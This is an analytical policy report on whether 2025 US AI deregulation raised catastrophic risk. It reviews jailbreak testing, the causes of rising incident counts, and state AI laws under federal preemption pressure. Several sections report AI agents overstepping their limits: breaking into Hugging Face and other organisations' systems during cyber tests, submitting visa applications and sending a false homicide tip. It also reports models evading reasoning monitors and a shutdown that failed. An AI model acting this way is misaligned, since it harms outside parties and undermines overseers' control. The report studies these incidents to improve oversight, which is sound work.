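In GPT-5.5, for example, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the model's refusals that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. The testers developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

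OpenAI published much more evidence for Astra. Without the other safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to defeat refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 83%.

The released product has further protections, including classifiers that block harmful answers. Four private testing organizations tried to defeat the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI did find new jailbreak methods in its own searches and added fixes for them. These tests are stronger evidence than an announcement, although OpenAI chose the testers and wrote the criteria.

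OpenAI tested its models for unauthorized actions by giving them very difficult hacking tasks and checking whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, but Astra did in none.

UK AISI reported a less reassuring result on September 28. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Neither test measured the product with all its protections on, but a different model appeared safer in each, so good behavior in one setting is weak evidence of good behavior in another. OpenAI had added a similar caution to its system card on September 9.

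A safeguard that works today, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, may also fail on a later model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. If later models can do this more reliably, a new safeguard lag will begin even if the monitors are still running.

A useful public record would therefore give both the date the developer turned the safeguard on and the date by which independent testers had tried for a stated number of hours and failed to defeat it. Each new model would need a new second date. If testers found a way through, as they did with GPT-5.5, the second date would stay blank until they had tested the repair.

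## Trends in AI incidents

If the 2025 deregulation made developers less careful, the number of incidents (harms and near misses) per hour of AI use should have risen.

Recorded AI incidents rose by about 55% in 2025, but they had risen by about as much in 2024, before the policy changed. A series of unauthorized actions by developers' own AI agents in 2026 is more relevant to catastrophic risk. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) There is no earlier count to compare these cases with, because the large searches that uncovered many of them began only in July 2026.

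### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news articles, groups those about the same event, and separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could have occurred. A tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity. A rise in both the MIT and AI Incident Database counts is therefore only one piece of evidence.

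All three depend largely on journalists. An event that no reporter hears about will usually be missing, and a year of intense press interest in AI will produce more entries even if AI causes no more harm than it did the year before.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, takes its incident totals from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that the Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Recorded incidents rose 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, so the annual growth rate did not increase after January 2025.

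These figures are not final, because editors keep adding older events. The 2024 edition of the index gave 123 incidents for 2023, and the next edition raised this to 149. Based on the totals Stanford first published, growth slowed from 89% to 55%.

Few of the entries relate closely to catastrophic risk. Williams and Scurrell review documented harms from 2017 to 2026, including a voice assistant that told a child to touch a coin to a live plug, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and a $25 million fraud using a deepfake video call. Automated espionage campaigns are among their few examples that resemble a route to catastrophe. These examples are not a representative sample, because the review focuses on how harm varies with the victim's age. Still, deepfake fraud alone could double the number of entries in a database, so a higher count would not necessarily mean that catastrophic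 risk had risen.

### Four reasons a count can rise

A count of incidents is the product of four quantities:

count = use × incidents per use × share detected × share reported

Use is how much people and companies run AI systems. The share detected is the fraction of incidents that somebody notices, and the share reported is the fraction of those that reach the database. Only the number of incidents per unit of use directly reflects how careful developers are, though it also depends on what the models can do.

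The count of AI incidents was 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. If detection and reporting stayed constant and use doubled, incidents per use fell by about 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78). If they stayed constant and use grew by only 30%, incidents per use rose by about 20%. The same count is therefore compatible with better or worse precautions, depending on how fast use grew, which nobody has measured well. If use doubled and reporters also became 20% more likely to cover an incident, incidents per use fell by about 35%.

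Total incidents are a better guide to overall risk than incidents per use, because the total can rise even when the rate falls. In the first case, people still suffered 55% more incidents in total. The rate is more useful for judging precautions.

The number of incidents counted inside AI companies also depends heavily on how much the models are run. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for example by bypassing a restriction. The total came from unnamed sources and combined internal tests with real-world events. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The sources also said that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a model misbehaved in 1.5% of a million runs, that alone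 would produce 15,000 incidents.

### Unauthorized actions by developers' own agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, to do better on a cybersecurity test. Altman called the break-in the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, according to Mills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A database would probably record this as one incident, although a count of misbehaving agents would give about 700.

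OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Anthropic was initially able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

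The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. On August 4, UK AISI disclosed a separate incident in which agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model targeted real people and organizations during a test, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to the company.

More disclosures followed in September. An OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, although investigators found no patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency responsible. OpenAI also found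 53 cases in which images from ChatGPT users had appeared on public image-hosting sites. Its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, but the company did not consider any of these actions breaches, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18 (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it disclosed in October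 as "minimal." The police objected that their cases involve real victims and grieving families.

| Incident | Affected party | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days until Hugging Face announced it, 8 to 10 until OpenAI disclosed its role |
| Access to three organizations, from April | Three organizations | Three to four months for the earliest |
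| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | Outside organizations | Seven to eight months |
| Medicare portal | Services Australia | 84 days |
| Visa applications, May and August | US State Department | About five months for the first, up to two for the rest |
| False homicide tip, July | Philadelphia police | About 11 weeks |

These delays seem fairly typical. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 from Manifold Security, which sells AI security products. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

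Much of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip in late September, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. Three days after identifying the July cases, it notified its evaluation partner and the organizations it could reach. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by months, compared with the days that faster notification would have saved.

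Attacks by outsiders using AI agents should be counted separately, because they depend on criminals' behavior as well as developers' precautions. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis company, disclosed one on October 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. In December, Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent searching for its cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

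Some events are hard to assign to either series without an investigation. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly accessed personal data. The regulator was still investigating it.

### Weaker precautions, stronger models or better disclosure

The developers' precautions were inadequate. Anthropic acknowledged that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, because the company had not said in its first reply.

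Precautions were inadequate in 2026, but they may have been no better in 2024. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations only in February 2025, so it could not have had an incident of this kind before the deregulation began.

Capability probably explains more. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that gets stuck after a few minutes is unlikely to break into a company, even if its test environment is just as badly secured. Newer models are not necessarily worse, however. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three models may have been reacting to a simulation, so these percentages may not apply to real systems.

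Better disclosure explains much of the timing. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and it found the January incident only because it kept looking. Without OpenAI's disclosure, several incidents might still be unknown. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. All the incidents in the table involve OpenAI or Anthropic models, but a developer that searched less thoroughly could look safer than either company.

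It is also unclear how the old federal policy would have prevented these events. Biden's order required reports, from which the government might have learned of weak controls sooner, but it did not require developers to isolate test environments from the internet. According to Mother Jones, the Trump administration also cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, in January 2025. Without the board, the country may learn less from each incident, and fewer incidents may come to light.

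The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that developers could not fully control their agents, but only weakly support the claim that deregulation was the reason. Suppose a series of incidents like this was 90% likely if deregulation raised catastrophic risk and 85% likely if it did not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.06, so someone who initially saw a 50% chance that deregulation raised the risk would raise that estimate to about 51%.

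### Near misses and Heinrich's ratio

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Federal guidance published in October 2026 uses a narrower definition, which Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and compromises its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that was not a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage would count as a near miss under the refinery tiers but could be a full incident under the federal guidance.

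The idea that many small accidents predict a large one goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportional number of serious ones.

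Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, objected that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original data are not available. He also argued that reducing the number of accidents does not reduce severe injuries at the same rate, because these often have different causes, as they did at the Texas City refinery.

Heinrich's ratio, which comes from factory accidents, cannot be applied mechanically to AI. If developers had 33,000 incidents under investigation, the ratio would imply about 100 major harms. No incident that the leading developers have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This shows that the ratio is a poor way to estimate the number of AI disasters, though it does not prove that the danger is low.

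A weaker version of Heinrich's idea is more plausible. We can learn something about large events from small ones if both have to get past the same protections. Suppose, to invent some figures, that agents escape their test environments 100 times a year, monitors miss 10% of these escapes, and 1% of the missed escapes reach a system where they could cause a disaster. We would then expect 100 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1, missed escapes a year to reach such a system. Nobody could estimate this rate by counting disasters over two or three years, but researchers could use near misses to estimate fairly quickly how often agents escape and how often monitors miss them.

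The calculation assumes that the protections fail independently, which may be wrong. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The model had justified the attack partly with the same faulty reasoning, so two protections could fail together.

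Some near misses are much closer to a catastrophe than others. The false homicide tip has little in common with a biological attack, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that has more in common with one. A few contractors gained access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The incident would add very little to a count of harms, even though it removed a safeguard against one of the main routes to catastrophe.

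An OpenAI incident on September 20 led to a pause in training. Tom's Hardware reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. A simple count of incidents would not show that detection worked but the shutdown failed, so a useful report would record both.

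### How reporting duties change the count

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) recommended systems for reporting harm that occurs after an AI model's release. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The state laws may not survive federal pressure.

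It is less clear whether companies must report incidents to the federal government. On October 9, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional," but Curi and colleagues found no stated penalty for companies that don't. Eight days later, Clayton said the group was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The October guidance is voluntary. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require reports to the Commerce Department and override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts.

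Reporting duties could raise the count of reported incidents even while risk falls. Suppose there are 90 incidents in one year and 60 in the next. If companies report 30% in the first year and 90% in the second, the count doubles from 27 to 54, although incidents have fallen by a third.

The increase may be smaller than expected because the reporting duties mostly cover severe events. Williams and Scurrell argue that high legal thresholds are one reason existing counts are too low. Under SB 53, for example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only outside testing. Most of the 2026 incidents took place in tests and injured nobody, so developers would probably not have to report them under those provisions.

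A reporting duty could also lower the incident count. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that searches its records thoroughly takes on more obligations than one that does not look. Hoefer cites a recommendation from GovAI, a think tank, to include near misses and encourage early, candid reports. Companies that come forward may need some protection, although too much would let careless developers avoid responsibility.

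### A better series

A better measure would be the number of incidents at each severity level per unit of agent use, under a reporting rule that doesn't change. Outside reviewers would need to assign the levels, because developers have an interest in choosing low ones. One possible scale follows.

| Level | Event | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent crosses a boundary but affects nobody outside the company | September 20 training incident |
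| 2 | An agent affects outsiders without entering a protected system | False homicide tip |
| 3 | An agent gains unauthorized access to an outsider's systems or data | Hugging Face break-in |
| 4 | An agent causes deaths, serious injuries or major damage | None disclosed |

AI use could be measured in agent-hours. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any given time, according to Scripps News. If that number stayed constant, they would work about 263 million agent-hours in a year. Ten level 3 incidents in that year would be a rate of 3.8 per 100 million agent-hours. If use doubled the next year and there were 15 incidents, the rate would fall to 2.9 even though the total rose by half. Both the rate and the total should be published, since the total matters more to potential victims.

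The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After a wider search, the total was seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. This nearly 3,000-fold drop does not mean the models became that much safer, because the wider search included many tasks in which a break-in was very unlikely. Cybersecurity tests, other research and customer use therefore each need their own rate.

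Outside reviewers could keep detection constant by examining a random sample of transcripts every quarter with the same method. When a better method became available, they could also apply it to the old samples. This would separate a real increase in incidents from an improvement in finding them.

Serious incidents would still be too rare for quick conclusions. If 15 level 3 incidents were spread at random over two years with equal AI use, there would be about a 15% chance that at least ten happened in the second year. A doubling from five to ten could therefore easily be chance. Level 1 and 2 incidents would be more common, but only those that share a cause with level 4 incidents would help much in estimating catastrophic risk.

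Incident data that begins in 2026 cannot be used to measure what changed in 2025. Developers that kept transcripts of agent use from 2024 could let reviewers use current methods to search them for incidents, which would provide at least a partial baseline from before the deregulation.

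## Whether state AI laws survive federal pressure

Now that Biden's reporting requirement is gone, most of the binding US rules written for frontier developers come from the states. If federal pressure had removed those rules too, developers would have had even fewer legal duties than they did after January 2025.

As of early December 2026, federal pressure does not appear to have removed any state law on catastrophic risk, although it helped stop a bill in Utah. Colorado replaced a prominent AI law under pressure, but that law dealt with discrimination.

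### How a state can lose a law

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. If the statute is silent, a court can still find implied preemption, for example because nobody could obey both laws at once. A federal law can set a ceiling, which blocks stricter state rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones.

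Courts can strike down a state law for other reasons, such as a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, and that also ends the duty the law imposed.

The federal government can also make a state law expensive to keep. It can withhold grants, within the limits Congress has set, or threaten a lawsuit that the state would have to pay to defend. The legislature may then soften the law even if neither Congress nor a court has required it to.

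Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has responded to each federal move since December 2025 by arguing that the administration cannot preempt state law on its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Following duties instead of bills

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Totals like these are a poor indicator of catastrophic risk because most state AI bills don't address it.

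A better measure than the number of laws is the status of each legal duty: in force, enacted but not yet due, delayed, weakened, blocked by a court, repealed, or withdrawn before passage. Suppose a law requires a safety plan, incident reports, an outside audit, and whistleblower protection, and the legislature then drops the audit and delays the reports by a year. The number of laws would be unchanged, but only two of the four duties would be intact.

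The measure has no baseline from before the deregulation, because no state had a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models in January 2025. California's governor had vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024, and he signed SB 53 a year later. Three states now have such a law, so "survival" refers only to duties that states created after federal policy had changed.

### Congress and the December order

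Supporters of preemption first tried Congress. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it. They then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. That failed in December, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Child-safety groups, populist Republicans and AI safety advocates united against both attempts because neither offered a meaningful federal standard to replace the state rules.

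Trump signed Executive Order 14365 later that month. Its best-known parts are the litigation task force and the threat to broadband funding, but the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also targets disclosure requirements. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws. These provisions matter more for catastrophic risk than the order's criticism of Colorado, because laws like SB 53 work largely through disclosure.

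The order also listed subjects that its draft legislation should leave to the states, such as child safety and states' own use of AI, but the list did not include catastrophic risk.

Commerce's list was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department had still not published it that spring. The delay mattered because the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication and the broadband condition applies to the states on the list. That condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which are part of the $42.5 billion program. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle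 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

On March 20, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework did not change any law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about when the federal ban on deceiving consumers preempts state AI laws. The December order had asked the FTC to explain when the ban preempts laws that make an AI model alter truthful answers, on the theory that a company could obey such a law only by deceiving its users. The draft's example was a law like Colorado's, but Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory applies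 poorly to catastrophic-risk laws, because a company can publish a safety plan without changing its model's answers.

### The lawsuits

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. In April, it moved to join a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

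The Justice Department supported xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. The ban had taken effect on August 1. The department cited Executive Order 14365 and argued that the ban was broader than federal law, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case concerned catastrophic risk.

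In November, the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has taken over the earlier group's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group will coordinate the department's civil suits on AI, but its stated focus is misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department could still bring more suits against states, but they may no longer be its priority.

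The greatest legal danger to catastrophic-risk laws may be a private lawsuit over training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law unlawfully compels it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on which test the appeals court applies. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which could put nearly any disclosure law at risk. The lower court refused to suspend the law, using an intermediate test under which the state needs a valid interest in the information. California wants an even more lenient test.

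A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could threaten SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would bind only federal courts in the western states, but companies could cite it elsewhere. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of the company's case at a hearing on November 18. If California lost, the 2025 deregulation would be at most partly to blame, because a company could have brought the same suit under any president.

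### From a freeze to a floor

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered a federal replacement. Large frontier developers would publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years, roughly ten times its current budget. The safety duties and the freeze would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

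The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Under the bill's Section 9(b), states could no longer create significant new duties for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. These are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

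On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan proposed making the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a limit on their laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Preemption could still return through the year-end defense bill, the route its supporters tried in 2025, because Congress had not settled the final text at the start of December. The House passed its version on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists an incident-reporting program for the military's own AI among the technology provisions, but no preemption of state laws. The November negotiations that Lau and colleagues describe concerned exports of AI chips to China.

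### State duties in December 2026

| Law or bill | Main duty | Who it covers | State of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
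| New York RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | Law, due in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose safety information | Frontier developers | Law, enacted by September 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Withdrawn before passage |
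| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Manage the risk of discrimination by AI | Developers and users of AI for decisions such as hiring and lending | Delayed, then repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notice, keep records and allow human review | Users and developers of automated tools for such decisions | Law, due in January 2027 |

The duties in the first five rows concern catastrophic risk at least in part. Four of them are law, and the fifth never passed. The two Colorado rows concern consumer protection.

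Two California bills from 2025 proposed outside checks on AI developers. SB 813 would let private bodies certify a developer's safety practices, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Neither was law at the end of 2025, so a tracker would have listed both as proposals.

### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new law as substantially narrower, with requirements for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review in place of a broad governance framework. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and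 testing requirements.

Federal pressure appears to have succeeded here, but Colorado might have weakened the act anyway. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the rewrite followed months of legal and political pressure. However, Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had tried and failed to amend it in 2025, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts.

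Colorado's retreat is almost no evidence about catastrophic risk, because a rule against biased hiring software does not prevent anyone from building a pathogen. At most, the retreat shows that a state may give way before a court forces it to, which could matter if the Justice Department later sues over a state law on frontier AI.

Utah's HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, is more relevant. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session.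 Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, he defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

The practical loss was probably small, because HB 286 would have covered much the same companies as SB 53 and set the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. People in Utah can also read the safety plans that companies publish for California. The bill would have been more valuable as a backup, because its requirements could have stayed in force if a court had blocked California's. A federal ceiling, however, would override both.

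### The case for one national standard

The industry argues that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He also warns that states may define AI products differently and that the costs will fall hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from the strictest states. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that a patchwork of state laws could make American AI less competitive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

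CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

The argument is fairly strong for rules on chatbots or hiring software, which affect thousands of companies. It is weaker for laws on frontier AI, because their revenue and computing thresholds exclude almost every small business and their existing duties rarely contradict each other. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York will require, also meets California's 15-day limit. The burden would grow if each state demanded a separate audit under its own standards.

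States reply that they acted because Congress did not. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting without preempting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, even though his own bill dealt with some of them. But he objects to freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

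The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on most of AI policy, since both accept some federal role. They disagree mainly about what should happen to state laws if the federal standard is weak. A strict federal law that replaced three state laws could reduce the risk, so a tracker should record each legal duty that is lost and what replaces it.

Trahan's floor would protect stricter state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose federal law required an annual audit and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required reports within 72 hours but no audit. The state law as a whole would not be clearly stricter or weaker. Comparing one duty at a time would solve this, because the state's 72-hour deadline could survive alongside the federal audit.

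### What survival can hide

A state law can survive federal pressure and still have little effect. SB 53's fines are tiny compared with the billions of dollars a company like Anthropic spends on computing. They may still affect a company's reputation, but only if officials check whether developers follow their frameworks. A tracker should therefore also record investigations, fines and the number of enforcement staff.

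Executive Order 14365 describes a way to disable a state AI law without repealing it. It tells agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless those states sign a binding agreement not to enforce the laws while they receive the money. Such a law would stay on the books, so a careless count could wrongly include it as in force.

Bills never introduced because of federal pressure are harder to detect. HB 286 left a public record because Fiefia had introduced it and the White House's letter became known. If a legislator in another state read that letter and decided not to write a bill, no database would show it. Interviews with legislators and their staff might reveal some of these cases. Counting frontier bills each year would help less, because AI's rapid progress also affects how many bills legislators write.

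Federal pressure may also have encouraged states to act. On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the proposed three-year freeze. That spring, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto. These events show that many states resisted the pressure, but not that it caused them to legislate. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before Trump's order.

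The survival of the frontier laws is thus some evidence that the 2025 deregulation did not raise the risk by removing state protections. It is much weaker evidence about developers' own precautions.

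## The capability gap between the United States and China

Supporters of the 2025 deregulation argued that it would keep American AI companies ahead of Chinese ones. The gap between the two countries' best models therefore measures the policy's promised benefit, while the other five indicators mostly measure its possible harms. A longer American lead might also reduce catastrophic risk, for example by giving developers more time to test their models.

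In most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap is poor evidence of whether deregulation raised catastrophic risk, because people disagree about whether a longer American lead makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes typical arguments for developing AI quickly. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and a month later OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the US by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thought the US was only six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts."

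### Three ways to measure the gap

Analysts measure the gap in at least three ways:

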